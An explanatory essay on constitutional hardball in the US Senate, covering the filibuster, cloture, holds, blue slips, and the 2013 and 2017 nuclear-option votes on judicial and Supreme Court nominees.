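# Constitutional hardball and the breakdown of restraint over Senate vetoes

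## How Senate vetoes work, and what constitutional hardball means

Constitutional hardball is a lawful political move that breaks or strains an unwritten understanding of how officials conduct government. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet named the practice in *Constitutional Hardball* (2004). Many of the best-known American examples come from the United States Senate, whose 100 members vote on laws and on the president's nominees for judgeships and high office. The Senate's rules and customs give the minority party, and sometimes a single senator, procedural vetoes, which are powers to block a decision without a majority against it. A majority of senators can abolish these vetoes at any time. For most of the twentieth century, majorities left them alone and minorities left most of their blocking power unused. Between 2003 and 2017 that restraint failed over judicial nominees, while the veto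 over ordinary legislation survived. Some of the powers people hold to stop an AI system or its deployment also rest on custom or on a company's promise, so it is similarly uncertain how long they would last.

### The filibuster, cloture, the hold and the blue slip

A filibuster blocks a Senate vote by keeping debate from ending. No rule creates the filibuster; it exists because of what the rules leave out, according to *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* (2017), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. The presiding officer must recognize any senator who asks to speak when nobody else has the floor, and that senator may usually talk for as long as he or she likes. No motion lets a simple majority close debate and then pass the measure. A simple majority can end debate by voting to "table" a measure, but that kills it. So a simple majority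 can reject a bill at once but must wait until no one wishes to speak before it can pass one. The rules limit each senator to two speeches a day on any one question, but this is a small obstacle because every new amendment counts as a new question.

Cloture is the vote that ends debate under the Senate's Rule XXII. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate normally votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before a simple majority decides the bill. In effect, 41 senators can stop most legislation, either on the motion to take the bill up or on the bill itself.

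Few filibusters now involve marathon speeches. Tushnet's (2003) newspaper column *Playing Politics With Judicial Nominees* described them as "more genteel operations", in which the Senate spends a few hours on the disputed matter and then returns to other work. Often the threat of a filibuster is enough. The majority leader may never call the bill up, or its sponsors may accept changes they dislike to avoid a filibuster. For that reason, the Congressional Research Service considers a definitive list of filibusters impossible. Counts of cloture motions are a poor substitute because Senate leaders also file them to manage the timetable when no filibuster is expected.

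The hold depends on the Senate's habit of doing business by unanimous consent. The majority leader asks that the chamber take up a bill or vote at a certain hour, and it does so unless a senator objects. A hold is a senator's notice to his or her party leader that an objection will come. It cannot defeat a bill by itself, but it forces the majority to spend days on cloture over something that might have passed in minutes. Because floor time is scarce, the leader often moves on to other business. A single objector can therefore cause considerable delay even when there is no real opposition. In the Congressional Record (2013), the official transcript of proceedings, Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, complained about a bill that one senator tied up for ten days after it had passed both Harkin's committee and the House of Representatives unanimously. The bill finally passed by unanimous consent.

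The blue slip applies to judges and comes earlier in the process. It is a form on which a senator from the nominee's home state approves or objects. The Congressional Research Service's *Majority Cloture for Nominations* (2013) describes it as an informal practice of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and its force depends on whether the committee's chairman chooses to honor an objection. If he does, one home-state senator can block a nominee before a filibuster becomes necessary, because in practice the Senate votes only on judicial nominees the committee has reported to the floor, unless every senator agrees to make an exception.

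### The nuclear option

The Senate's written rules make the 60-vote requirement very hard to remove. Cloture on a proposal to amend the standing rules takes two-thirds of the senators present and voting, or 67 if all 100 vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate* (2013). If amending the text of Rule XXII were the only way to change its effect, 34 senators could protect it indefinitely.

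Would-be reformers long argued that the two-thirds requirement does not bind a new Congress. They point out that the Constitution lets each house determine its own rules, which they take to mean by majority vote, as the House of Representatives does on the first day of each Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Opponents answer that the Senate never starts afresh, since only about a third of its seats come up at each election and its rules carry over. Some opponents belonged to the majority party, including Carl Levin, a Democrat from Michigan. In January 2013 he read the Senate an old warning from his former colleague Robert Byrd about the consequences of changing the rules by majority vote (*Extension of Morning Business*, Congressional Record, 2013).

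The nuclear option avoids the argument by leaving the text of the rules unchanged. Instead, a simple majority votes to set a new precedent that lowers the cloture threshold or otherwise changes how a rule applies. The Senate applies its rules according to its past decisions, and a nonpartisan official, the Parliamentarian, advises the presiding officer on them. Any senator may appeal the presiding officer's ruling, and the Senate's vote on the appeal settles what the rule means. On November 21, 2013, a Democratic majority used this power during the Senate's consideration of Patricia Millett's nomination to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Congressional Research Service describes the steps.

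1. Cloture on Millett had failed on October 31, by 55 votes to 38, and the majority leader, Harry Reid, had entered a motion to reconsider that vote. On November 21 the Senate agreed, 57 to 40, to take up his motion and then, 57 to 43, to reconsider. These votes brought the cloture motion back, and senators may not debate a cloture motion.
2. Reid raised a point of order, which is a formal claim about what the rules require. He claimed that cloture on all nominations except those to the Supreme Court "is by majority vote", in the words of the Congressional Record.
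3. The chair (the senator presiding, in this case the Democrat Patrick Leahy) ruled against him. The text of Rule XXII plainly called for three-fifths.
4. Reid appealed. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, asked whether a simple majority could overturn the ruling, and the chair confirmed that it could. Forty-eight senators voted to uphold the ruling and 52 to overturn it. The Congressional Record lists Leahy among the 52, voting against his own ruling, and Levin among the 48.
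5. McConnell then raised a point of order of his own, that nominations still needed three-fifths. The chair now ruled against him on the strength of the new precedent, and the Senate upheld that ruling, 52 to 48. Cloture on Millett passed with 55 votes, five short of what it would have needed earlier in the day.

The two-thirds requirement did not apply because it covers only proposals to amend the text of the rules. No such proposal was before the Senate, and the text of Rule XXII did not change. Debate was the harder obstacle. Senators can usually debate an appeal without limit, so opponents can filibuster it, and the majority would then need 60 votes to remove the 60-vote requirement. But when an appeal arises from a question that senators may not debate, they vote on the appeal without debate too. The opening votes on reconsideration provided such a question.

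In 2005, the Congressional Research Service's *Changing Senate Rules or Procedures* examined several possible routes for such a maneuver and found that each would require the Senate to overturn or reinterpret at least one of its precedents. The 2013 vote showed a working route that others could follow. On April 6, 2017, the Senate, by then under Republican control, extended majority cloture to Supreme Court nominees by voting on an appeal from the chair's ruling (Congressional Research Service, 2017).

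Senators disagreed at the time about whether the majority had cheated. Harkin insisted that it had broken no rule, because the rules allow a majority to overturn the chair's rulings and the Senate had done so many times. Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, called the move a naked power grab and objected that senators had no chance to debate it beforehand. Both can be right, since Harkin was talking about what the rules permit and Grassley about what senators had come to expect of one another.

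### The restraint on each side

If 51 senators can change the effect of any threshold in the rules, a written supermajority requirement gives the minority little protection. The vetoes have depended on restraint by both sides, with the minority not blocking everything it could and the majority not abolishing the veto when the minority uses it.

The history of nominations suggests that Senate minorities once held back from using the filibuster. The Senate extended the cloture rule to nominations in 1949, but no senator filed a cloture motion on one until 1968, according to the Congressional Research Service. A determined group could have tried to filibuster a nominee at any time in those years. This evidence is only suggestive, because a filibuster can take place without a cloture motion, and a president can withhold a nominee who seems likely to be filibustered.

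A more recent case of restraint by the majority began in January 2021, when Democrats took control of a Senate split 50–50, with the vice president breaking ties. Republican filibusters stopped much of their program, and calls from the party's left to abolish the filibuster failed, as the Pew Research Center reported at the time. In an evenly divided Senate, the nuclear option needs the vote of every member of the majority, so one or two reluctant senators can preserve the filibuster even if the rest of their party wants to end it. Its survival therefore does not by itself show that the party was holding back.

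Each side's restraint gives the other a reason to continue its own. If a minority filibusters everything, the veto blocks so much that the majority has less to lose by ending it. And if a majority ends the veto at its first defeat, later minorities will see that using it sparingly would have gained them nothing. Political scientists call this restraint forbearance, which means not using a legal power to the full, in the expectation that rivals will hold back too. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt regard institutional forbearance and mutual toleration as the two norms that matter most to a democracy's survival. Mutual toleration is each party's acceptance that its opponents are legitimate rivals with an equal right to compete for power and to govern. The norms are connected because a party that sees its opponents as a danger to the country wants to keep them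 out of power, and so has little reason to leave a legal power unused. Levitsky and Ziblatt call the opposite of forbearance constitutional hardball, a phrase they borrow from Tushnet.

Forbearance can be pure calculation, whereas a constitutional norm is an unwritten rule that officials follow from a sense of obligation and that courts do not enforce. Joseph Fishkin and David Pozen, two American law professors, call such a norm by an older name, "constitutional convention". Their paper *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* (2018) describes these norms as developing piecemeal out of practice and being upheld by political punishment and perhaps conscience. A Senate minority that spares a nominee because it has no time to fight is not following a norm, and neither is a majority that keeps the filibuster because it lacks the votes to end it. Such restraint looks the same from outside as following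 a norm, but it is less likely to last once time or votes become available.

### What counts as constitutional hardball

Tushnet identified three features of the practice. The move must be defensible under standard constitutional doctrine, "though sometimes only barely so". It must clash with settled "pre-constitutional understandings", his term for the assumptions that go without saying when a system of government is working. The stakes must also be extremely high, involving control over the national government as a whole. His main examples were the impeachment of President Bill Clinton, the Democratic filibusters of President George W. Bush's judicial nominees in 2002 and 2003, and Republican efforts in Colorado and Texas to redraw electoral districts in the middle of a decade. He also treated the events around *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the Supreme Court asserted its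 power to strike down laws, as an early episode of hardball.

Because a hardball move is lawful, the injured side cannot challenge it in court, and Fishkin and Pozen observe that this only sharpens that side's sense of foul play. The injured side can, however, respond with hardball of its own.

"Pre-constitutional understandings" is a vague phrase, and Fishkin and Pozen try to make it more precise by describing two forms of hardball. In one, a political actor violates or strains a constitutional norm for partisan ends. They include "strains" because people who make such moves often believe, or at least claim, that the norm never covered the case. Defenders of the Republican refusal to consider Merrick Garland for the Supreme Court in 2016 argued along those lines. "Partisan" here refers to the aims of one side in a political conflict, whether or not the sides are the two parties. The nuclear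 option of 2013 clearly fits this form.

In the other form of hardball, one side tries to change a settled reading of the Constitution in a way that opponents can reasonably see as unusually aggressive or as self-entrenching, meaning that it helps lock in that side's own power. Trying to change constitutional law is ordinary politics, and people often do it through lawsuits and test legislation. It becomes hardball when someone takes a position that most lawyers had thought plainly wrong and uses a momentary advantage, such as five votes on the Supreme Court, to turn it into law without the long public argument that usually comes first. Many liberals saw the early litigation against President Barack Obama's health care law this way, and many conservatives said much the same of his programs to defer the deportation of millions of immigrants without waiting for Congress.

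Fishkin and Pozen think every act of constitutional hardball creates some risk for the system, but they do not use the term to condemn a move. They think particular acts may still be justified, though they do not specify when. They also drop Tushnet's requirement that control of the whole national government be at stake, so their definition covers many smaller fights.

### Three cases

In June 1968 Chief Justice Earl Warren said he would retire once the Senate had confirmed a successor. President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat near the end of his term, nominated Abe Fortas, who was already on the Court. Republicans and conservative Southern Democrats filibustered. On October 1 the cloture motion fell 14 votes short, and Johnson withdrew the nomination. After the election the new Republican president, Richard Nixon, filled the seat with Warren Burger. Nobody had stopped a Supreme Court nomination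 by filibuster before, and observers at the time suspected that the senator leading the effort meant to keep the seat open for Nixon to fill.

The filibuster was lawful, and a seat on the Court matters a great deal, but it is less clear whether the filibuster broke a norm. Senators may not have done it before because they had few occasions to, rather than because they felt obliged not to. Their motives were also mixed, since some of Fortas's ethical problems had become public before the vote. The coalition crossed party lines, but it could still count as partisan in Fishkin and Pozen's broad sense of the word. They call the case an "interesting if imperfect precursor", which seems about right. The case is weaker still under Tushnet's definition, because one seat, even the chief justice's, falls well short of control over the national government.

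The pro forma sessions of 2007 are a clearer example. The Constitution lets a president fill vacancies temporarily, without the Senate's consent, while the Senate is in recess. Senate Democrats, then in the majority, began holding brief sessions, opened and closed with a tap of the gavel, so that President Bush would have no recess in which to appoint anyone. Many people thought this was legal but troubling, and Fishkin and Pozen class it as hardball because it strained a constitutional norm for partisan ends. The Supreme Court later accepted such sessions as genuine in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), so the tactic meets the requirement of legality. Democrats could reply that a president who uses recess appointments to get around the Senate also strains a norm. Tushnet's third feature again fits badly, since the dispute was over particular posts.

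A filibuster of an ordinary bill is not hardball. It frustrates a majority, perhaps on something important, and is as lawful as the filibuster of Fortas, but it violates no settled expectation. Tushnet wrote in March 2003 that the Senate had become used to filibusters, and senators of both parties now routinely plan for 60 votes. A filibuster can therefore be routine against a bill but hardball against a judge, as Tushnet judged the filibusters of Bush's nominees to be. Whether a move is hardball also depends on when it is made, because if a party breaks an understanding often enough, people come to expect it and the understanding no longer exists to be broken.

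### Hardball as a passing phase or a permanent possibility

According to Tushnet, hardball happens at particular moments in history, when political actors see a chance to transform the constitutional order permanently. In a 2008 reply to critics, he made this part of the definition, calling hardball a "transitional phenomenon". Jack Balkin, another constitutional scholar, thinks it is more general. He argues that people play hardball to establish their reading of the Constitution and also simply to stay in power, a motive not limited to any era. On his blog, Balkinization (2017), he describes hardball as stretching or defying unspoken rules of fair play that the law does not clearly require, without restricting it to any period. He uses this description to distinguish hardball from a constitutional crisis, which is what people often call it. Fishkin and Pozen agree with Balkin but allow that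 hardball may be more common when a new order seems within reach.

The two views imply different futures for the Senate's vetoes. If hardball belongs to transitions, it should subside once one side has won and new understandings have settled, and restraint could then return without anyone designing it. If hardball can break out at any time, restraint needs constant maintenance, and a quiet period is weak evidence that it will last. The views differ less in practice, because Tushnet held in 2004 that the United States had been in an extended transformation since about 1980. A transition that long is hard to distinguish from normal politics, which makes his claim hard to test.

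Balkin's version fits the Senate better. The pro forma sessions were meant to keep a president from filling certain jobs, and it is hard to see a new constitutional order in them. Tushnet has a fair reply about judges, who serve for life. A series of fights over single seats can lead to control of the courts, even if no single fight looks like a transformation.

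## The fight over judicial nominees, 2003 to 2017

After Republicans won the Senate in the 1994 elections, they could stop President Bill Clinton's judicial nominees without a filibuster. They controlled the Judiciary Committee and the floor schedule, so they could decline to act on a nomination. *The “Memorandum of Understanding”* (Oleszek 2005), a Congressional Research Service report, reports that more than 60 Clinton candidates never received a hearing or waited years for any action. Filibusters on the floor were rarer, and many of a nominee's opponents would not join one. In 2000, 39 senators voted against confirming Richard Paez to a federal appeals court, but only 14 had voted against ending debate on him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cloture Attempts on Nominations*. Mitch McConnell later told the Senate that he had voted for cloture on appeals court nominees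 in those years knowing that it would lead to their confirmation.

### The Democratic filibusters of 2003 and 2004

Democrats held the Senate from June 2001 to November 2002, after one senator left the Republican Party, and they blocked several of President George W. Bush's judicial nominees. Republicans won back the majority in the 2002 elections, so Democrats no longer controlled the Judiciary Committee or the Senate's schedule, and the filibuster was the strongest veto they had left.

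Senate Democrats filibustered Miguel Estrada, whom Bush had nominated to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Estrada had immigrated from Honduras and had argued 15 cases before the Supreme Court. The Senate voted on cloture seven times but never reached the 60 votes needed to end debate. The last vote was 55 to 43, and Estrada withdrew. In 2003 and 2004, the Senate refused cloture on ten of Bush's judicial nominees, all of them to appeals courts.

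Appeals courts were worth this effort because they decide most of the important cases. Oleszek notes that the Supreme Court then decided about 80 cases a year and the regional appeals courts more than 63,000. Presidents also look to these courts for future justices. Three of the nine justices in 2005 had served on the D.C. Circuit, so a senator who blocked Estrada might also keep him off the Supreme Court later.

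Democrats argued that the nominees they blocked were outside the judicial mainstream. The filibusters also looked like repayment for the treatment of Clinton's nominees, and Oleszek quotes a journalist who likened the fights to blood feuds. Republicans answered that Democrats had invented a new tactic, and the voting record gives that complaint some support. Senators had filed cloture motions on appeals court nominees since 1980, but before 2003 the Senate had confirmed every nominee who faced one. In 2003 most of the Democratic minority voted against cloture repeatedly until the nominations failed.

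The filibusters kept the Senate from confirming any of the ten nominees during that Congress. They also gave Republicans a reason to look for a way around the 60-vote threshold.

### The agreement of fourteen senators

Republicans held 55 seats after the 2004 elections, and their leader, Bill Frist, proposed that every judicial nominee get a vote after 100 hours of debate. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, refused any limit on the filibuster. Talks ended on May 16, 2005, and two days later Frist brought up Priscilla Owen, one of the ten blocked nominees. He planned to let a cloture vote fail on May 24 and then use the nuclear option.

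Republicans called this the "constitutional option" because, in their view, the Constitution requires only a majority to confirm a judge. Democrats replied that the Constitution does not require the Senate to vote on nominees at all. Reid said that "nowhere in that document" is there such a duty, a statement that PolitiFact's *Harry Reid says unlike GOP Senate Democrats never* later contrasted with his position in 2016. Democrats also threatened to slow all but the most essential Senate business if Frist went ahead.

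On May 23 seven Republicans and seven Democrats signed an agreement that left each side without the votes it needed. The seven Republicans promised not to support the nuclear option on judges. That left Frist with 48 votes, two short of the 50 he needed if Vice President Dick Cheney broke a tie. The seven Democrats promised to filibuster judicial nominees only in "extraordinary circumstances". Without them, the Democrats and the independent who sided with them had 38 votes, three fewer than a filibuster needs. The signers also agreed to end debate on Owen, Janice Rogers Brown and William Pryor, but made no such promise about two other nominees, William Myers and Henry Saad.

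After the agreement, many senators voted to end debate on nominees they opposed. Forty-three senators opposed Owen's confirmation, but only 18 voted against ending debate, while 81 voted for it. In 2006, 42 senators voted against confirming Samuel Alito to the Supreme Court, one more than a filibuster needs, but only 25 had voted to keep debate open. According to Gerhardt and Painter (2012), the agreement held for the rest of Bush's presidency and there were no filibusters of judicial nominations. The votes against cloture on Alito look like an attempt at one, but no judicial nominee failed that way in those years.

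Some of this restraint was probably strategic. The day after the agreement, Frist told the Senate that the constitutional option "remains on the table" and that he would not hesitate to use it (Congressional Record, 2005). Democrats who opposed Alito but voted to end debate may have felt bound by the agreement, or may only have wanted to save the filibuster for a better occasion.

The agreement was also fragile. Each signer had to use "his or her own discretion and judgment" to decide what counted as extraordinary, according to the text reproduced in JURIST's *Memorandum on judicial nominations and filibusters* (2005). One signer thought an extreme ideology could qualify, while another thought that attacks on a nominee's ideology could not. Frist said he worried that the words would mean little if they covered someone like Estrada. The agreement bound only its fourteen signers, and only until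 that Congress ended in January 2007. Nobody had given up the claim that a majority could abolish the filibuster, and Republicans had shown how a majority might try to do it.

### The parties change places

When Barack Obama became president in 2009, Democrats held the Senate, and each party adopted roughly the position its opponents had held four years earlier. Republican senators wrote to Obama, asking him to consult them about judges from their states and threatening to filibuster if he did not. Right Wing Watch, a liberal site that monitors conservative groups, complained that the senators had turned the 2005 standard, which reserved filibusters for extraordinary cases, into a threat against every nominee. A conservative activist had argued that any "extreme" nominee would meet that standard.

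Democrats' own earlier statements were equally awkward for them. In 2006 Reid called the defeat of the nuclear option "my proudest moment as a minority leader", and Charles Grassley read the passage back to the Senate in 2013. Then-Senator Joe Biden had warned Republicans in 2005 that they would not hold power forever.

Republicans did not block every nominee they opposed. In 2009 the Senate voted 70 to 29 to end debate on David Hamilton, an appeals court nominee. Thirty-nine senators then voted against confirming him, so at least ten of his opponents had declined to filibuster. In 2011, however, Republicans stopped two appeals court nominees, Goodwin Liu and Caitlin Halligan, with 43 and 45 votes against ending debate.

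Democrats complained more often about delay. In a statement in the Congressional Record, they accused Republicans of leaving ten judicial nominees without a vote at the end of 2009, and of requiring cloture even for nominees whom the Senate later confirmed unanimously. In 2010, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 0 to end debate on Barbara Keenan's nomination and then confirmed her by the same margin. Forcing such a vote only delays confirmation, but it uses time the majority could spend on other nominees and bills.

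### The truces of 2011 and 2013

In January 2011 some Democrats wanted to change the filibuster rule by majority vote at the start of the new Congress. Reid and McConnell, the two party leaders, agreed on an informal truce instead. Reid would give the minority more chances to amend bills, and McConnell would discourage filibusters of motions to take bills up. Both promised not to support a rule change by simple majority in that Congress or the next. Before that Congress ended, it removed 169 posts from Senate confirmation, by McConnell's count. The Senate also created a faster route for 272 others.

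These steps made routine appointments easier but did not settle the contested ones. In 2011 Republicans blocked Richard Cordray, Obama's choice to lead the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, with 45 votes against cloture. Reid said Republicans did not doubt Cordray's ability but wanted to weaken the law that had created the bureau. If he was right, the minority was using its power over an appointment to bargain over a law it lacked the votes to repeal. Over 2011 and 2012 senators filed cloture motions on 33 nominations, then a record.

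The leaders tried again in January 2013. For the rest of that Congress, the Senate cut the time for debate after cloture from 30 hours to eight for most executive nominees and to two for district judges, who sit in the federal trial courts. McConnell understood Reid to have promised no more rule changes except through the regular procedure, which required a two-thirds vote for cloture. Reid understood Republicans to have promised to process nominations promptly except in extraordinary circumstances. Three weeks later, by Reid's account, Republicans filibustered Chuck Hagel, a former Republican senator and Obama's nominee for secretary of defense. On its second attempt, the Senate voted 71 to 27 to end debate, and then confirmed him.

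By July Reid was threatening to abolish the filibuster for executive nominees, and Republicans gave way on several of them. The Senate ended debate on Cordray by 71 votes to 29, and on Thomas Perez, the nominee for secretary of labor, by 60 to 40, the minimum needed. In exchange, Obama replaced two nominees to the National Labor Relations Board, and the Senate confirmed the replacements. Republicans kept the filibuster, and Obama filled posts that had been vacant for months or years.

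McConnell thought the truce left judges out. On July 14, Reid had said on television, "We're not touching judges." Reid later complained that Republicans kept obstructing executive nominees as if there had been no agreement. Each leader could cite a promise the other had made, and no neutral party was responsible for deciding who had broken one.

Repeated threats also became less effective. McConnell complained in November that the threat to change the rules had gone from "biannual" to annual to quarterly, and that Republicans were tired of having a gun to their heads. A minority that gives way to keep its veto wants some assurance that the majority will leave the veto alone. If the majority makes the same threat a few months later, the minority has less reason to give way again.

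### The D.C. Circuit and the vote of November 21, 2013

The dispute that ended the July truce was again about the D.C. Circuit. The court hears many challenges to federal regulations, and regulation mattered more to Obama after his party lost the House in 2010. The court had 11 judgeships and eight active judges, four appointed by presidents of each party. The Senate had confirmed one Obama nominee, Srikanth Srinivasan, 97 to 0 in May. Obama then nominated three more at once, including Patricia Millett. Republicans blocked all three over about three weeks.

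Republicans argued that the D.C. Circuit did not need more judges. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial that Grassley placed in the Congressional Record (2013) put the court's load at 149 appeals a year for each active judge, compared with a national average of 383. Grassley said Republicans were only holding Democrats to their own standard, because Democrats had used the same argument in 2006 to block Peter Keisler, one of Bush's nominees to the court.

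Democrats answered that the court's cases were unusually complex. Carl Levin pointed out that the law set the number of judgeships and that Republicans lacked the votes to reduce it. He thought they were trying to get the same result by refusing to fill the seats. Reid added that Republicans had blocked four of Obama's five nominees to the court, while Democrats had approved four of Bush's six.

The workload argument changed the purpose of the filibuster. Democrats had filibustered Estrada and the other nine because they objected to the nominees themselves, so Bush could have nominated someone more acceptable. Republicans now objected to filling the seats at all, so Reid could no longer get judges onto the court by offering a compromise candidate.

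On November 21, Reid used the nuclear option to make majority cloture the rule for every nomination except those to the Supreme Court. The vote was 52 to 48, with three Democrats, Levin, Joe Manchin and Mark Pryor, joining all 45 Republicans in opposition. Reid also cited delays to executive nominees. By his count, 75 were ready for a vote and had waited an average of 140 days. President Obama supported the change, saying that only 20 executive nominees had needed to overcome filibusters in the six decades before he took office, compared with nearly 30 in his first five years.

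McConnell answered that, before the D.C. Circuit dispute, the Senate had confirmed 215 of Obama's judicial nominees and rejected two, a rate of 99 percent. The Senate Republican Policy Committee (2013) counted 38 judges confirmed in Obama's second term by November 21, 2013, compared with 14 in Bush's by the same date in 2005. Obama himself had told donors in early November 2013 that he was "matching the pace of previous presidents" on district judges and was only a little behind on appeals judges, The Washington Times (2013) reported.

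These figures weaken the claim that Republicans were refusing to confirm judges in general. They are not evidence against the complaint about delay, because McConnell's rate leaves out nominees who were still waiting and counts a judge confirmed after a year the same as one confirmed in a month. Comparisons between years are also unreliable, since a president with more vacancies to fill will usually appoint more judges. Reid noted that one federal judgeship in ten was vacant. The Democrats' best evidence concerned the D.C. Circuit and executive posts.

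### Why cloture motions are a poor count of filibusters

Reid's most widely repeated claim was that there had been 168 filibusters of nominations in American history, half of them under Obama. The number came from a Congressional Research Service memo that counted cloture motions, including votes to reconsider them. Eighty-two of the 168 involved nominations made since 2009.

Reid's office first made the claim in a graphic that described the 168 as nominees. *Harry Reid says 82 presidential nominees have been blocked under President Barack Obama* (Jacobson, 2013), a PolitiFact fact-check, found that some nominees had faced several motions, including seven for Estrada. Jacobson counted 147 nominees, 68 before Obama and 79 under him. The correction slightly raised the share under Obama, to more than half, and Reid's office changed the graphic.

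Cloture motions are an unreliable measure of filibusters, even when counted by nominee, because a nominee's supporters file them, sometimes only to save time, while opponents conduct the filibusters. Reid also told the Senate that 23 district court nominees had faced filibusters in the country's history, 20 of them under Obama. The Congressional Research Service lists exactly 23 district court nominations with cloture motions, and the Senate confirmed all of them. For 19 of Obama's 20, senators withdrew the motion before voting on it. Fourteen of those 19 nominees were then confirmed by voice vote or with no more than two votes against.

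Some of the 19 may still have faced real obstruction. Republicans may have refused to schedule votes until the motions pressured them into a deal, but the motions alone do not show whether this happened.

The count also misses filibusters. A hold can keep a nomination off the floor, so no one can file for cloture on it. Before 2013, the parties sometimes agreed to a time limit and a 60-vote threshold for confirmation, which gave the minority its veto without a cloture motion. The record before 1949 is even less complete, because the cloture rule did not yet cover nominations, and until 1929 the Senate normally considered them in closed session. Reid's claim about "230-plus years" therefore rested on data from only the 64 years between 1949 and 2013.

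Counting only the nominations on which the Senate refused cloture gives a different result. The table covers only judicial nominations. It follows the Congressional Research Service's list and adds the three D.C. Circuit nominations of late 2013.

| President | Judicial nominations with a cloture motion | Nominations on which the Senate refused cloture |
|---|---|---|
| Before Clinton (1968–1992) | 8 | 2 |
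| Clinton (1993–2000) | 5 | 1 |
| George W. Bush (2001–2008) | 23 | 10 |
| Obama (2009 to November 21, 2013) | 36 | 7 |

Obama's judges faced more obstruction than Bush's when measured by cloture motions, and in a shorter time, but less when measured by refusals of cloture. The figures count nominations rather than people, so Halligan accounts for two of the seven refusals under Obama. A refusal was not always final, as the Senate later confirmed Owen, Brown and Pryor, as well as the three D.C. Circuit nominees.

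Each party measured filibusters in the way that suited it. Ben Cardin, a Democrat, relied on the number of cloture motions. The Daily Beast's *Did the GOP Filibuster More Obama Court Nominees Than All Others Combined* found that 36 judicial nominees had faced such motions before Obama and another 36 between 2009 and 2013. Republicans counted the nominees who had failed. Orrin Hatch claimed in the Congressional Record in July 2013 that there had been five times as many judicial filibusters by the same point in Bush's presidency as under Obama. National Review's *Dana Milbank’s Absurd Filibuster Propaganda* included executive posts and counted 14 blocked nominees under Bush and at most 11 under Obama.

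Neither measure fully reflects the Democrats' complaint, since neither records how long a nominee waited. The Congressional Research Service doubts that any single measure could work, because a filibuster depends on intent, and the same speech or objection may be meant to block a vote or be part of ordinary debate. The data do support the narrower conclusion that, whatever each side's motives, the Senate could no longer rely on unanimous consent for contested nominations. Senators filed cloture motions on only 12 nominations in all from 1967 to 1992, but on at least 14 in every Congress between 2003 and 2013 except one.

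### From the 2013 vote to the Garland vacancy

The new threshold gave Democrats what they most wanted, an end to debate on all three D.C. Circuit nominees and on Mel Watt, a congressman whom Republicans had kept from a housing finance post. But confirmation still took time, because each contested nominee had to go through the waiting periods of the cloture process, and the Senate could not process several nominees together without unanimous consent.

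Nominations that the Senate has not acted on normally return to the president at the end of a session unless senators agree to keep them. In December 2013, Republicans refused to let any pending judicial nominations carry over. Patrick Leahy, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, said this had never happened before. His committee would have to repeat work it had already done. Roll Call's *Senate on Record Setting Filibuster Pace* (2013) described the refusal as one of a series of responses to the nuclear option. These tactics slowed Democrats down but could not defeat a nominee who had majority support.

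The 2014 elections gave Republicans a Senate majority and, with it, control of the Judiciary Committee and the floor schedule. Under the 2013 precedent, a simple majority could end debate on a lower-court nominee, but only if the majority leader, now Mitch McConnell, brought the nomination up. The Senate confirmed about 20 district and appeals judges in 2015 and 2016, compared with nearly 70 in Bush's last two years, when Democrats held the majority. Republicans defended the slower pace by pointing to the large number of judges Obama had already appointed. They also left the 2013 precedent in place, although they had condemned it, and it would help them when their party next won the presidency.

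The slowdown resembled the treatment of Clinton's nominees, and Democrats had no procedural answer to it because a minority can use the filibuster to block a vote but not to force one. For the same reason, the nuclear option had been most useful to Democrats while they held both the presidency and the Senate, which they did for only about 13 months after they invoked it.

Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, more than eleven months before the next president would take office. McConnell announced that the Senate would leave the seat empty until then so that voters could have a say through the presidential election. Obama nominated Merrick Garland on March 16. Orrin Hatch had called Garland a "consensus nominee" in 2010, but Republicans refused to hold a hearing. *Going to Extremes*, an account by Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, stressed that Republicans had announced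 this position before Obama chose anyone. They objected to filling the vacancy at all, as they had with the D.C. Circuit seats in 2013, so a more moderate nominee could not overcome the objection.

The parties again switched positions on whether nominees deserve a vote. Reid now said that the Senate was failing its constitutional duty by refusing to consider Garland, and a television interviewer played him his own 2005 statement. McConnell had to explain a similar reversal. Before the 2016 election, some Republicans, including John McCain, suggested that they might also block any nominee Hillary Clinton put forward, though McCain later partly retreated.

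Fishkin and Pozen's *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* describes the Democratic response as "comparatively muted". Some commentators urged Obama to appoint Garland during a recess, or to claim that the Senate's failure to act had forfeited its right to object. He did neither. Republicans kept the seat open with little immediate harm to themselves, and Donald Trump's victory in November meant that a Republican president would fill it.

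### The Gorsuch filibuster and the vote of April 6, 2017

When Trump nominated Neil Gorsuch, Democrats were in the minority and had only one veto over nominations left. Reid's 2013 rule change had exempted the Supreme Court, so ending debate on Gorsuch still took 60 votes. Progressive groups pressed Democratic senators to filibuster, and many Democrats regarded the seat as Garland's.

On April 6, 2017, the cloture vote on Gorsuch's nomination failed, 55 to 45. McConnell supported Gorsuch but voted no because only a senator on the winning side could move to reconsider the vote. *Senate Proceedings Establishing Majority Cloture for Supreme Court Nominations* (Heitshusen, 2017) describes what followed. The new Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, tried to postpone the matter until April 24 and lost, 48 to 52. McConnell then claimed that the 2013 precedent already applied to all nominations. The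 presiding officer ruled that it did not cover the Supreme Court, and the Senate overturned the ruling, 52 to 48. The Senate confirmed Gorsuch the next day, 54 to 45.

McConnell got his vote on the appeal the same way Reid had in 2013, by bringing back a failed cloture motion that senators could not debate. On the day of the 2013 vote, Grassley had told Democrats that Republicans would one day confirm justices with 51 votes too. Levin had warned that later majorities would also feel free to use the method on legislation.

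By the time of the Gorsuch vote, senators had almost stopped opposing a nominee without also trying to block a vote on him. Eleven years earlier, 42 senators had opposed Alito's confirmation, but only 25 had voted to keep debate open. Forty-five opposed Gorsuch's confirmation, and 44, not counting McConnell, voted to keep debate open.

Democrats did not stop Gorsuch, and they lost the 60-vote threshold for later Supreme Court nominees. It is hard to say how much that loss hurt them. Republicans were willing to abolish the filibuster for Gorsuch and might well have done so for the next nominee. If so, Democrats would have gained little by not filibustering Gorsuch.

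The moves below are in order of date, with the reasons that each side gave at the time.

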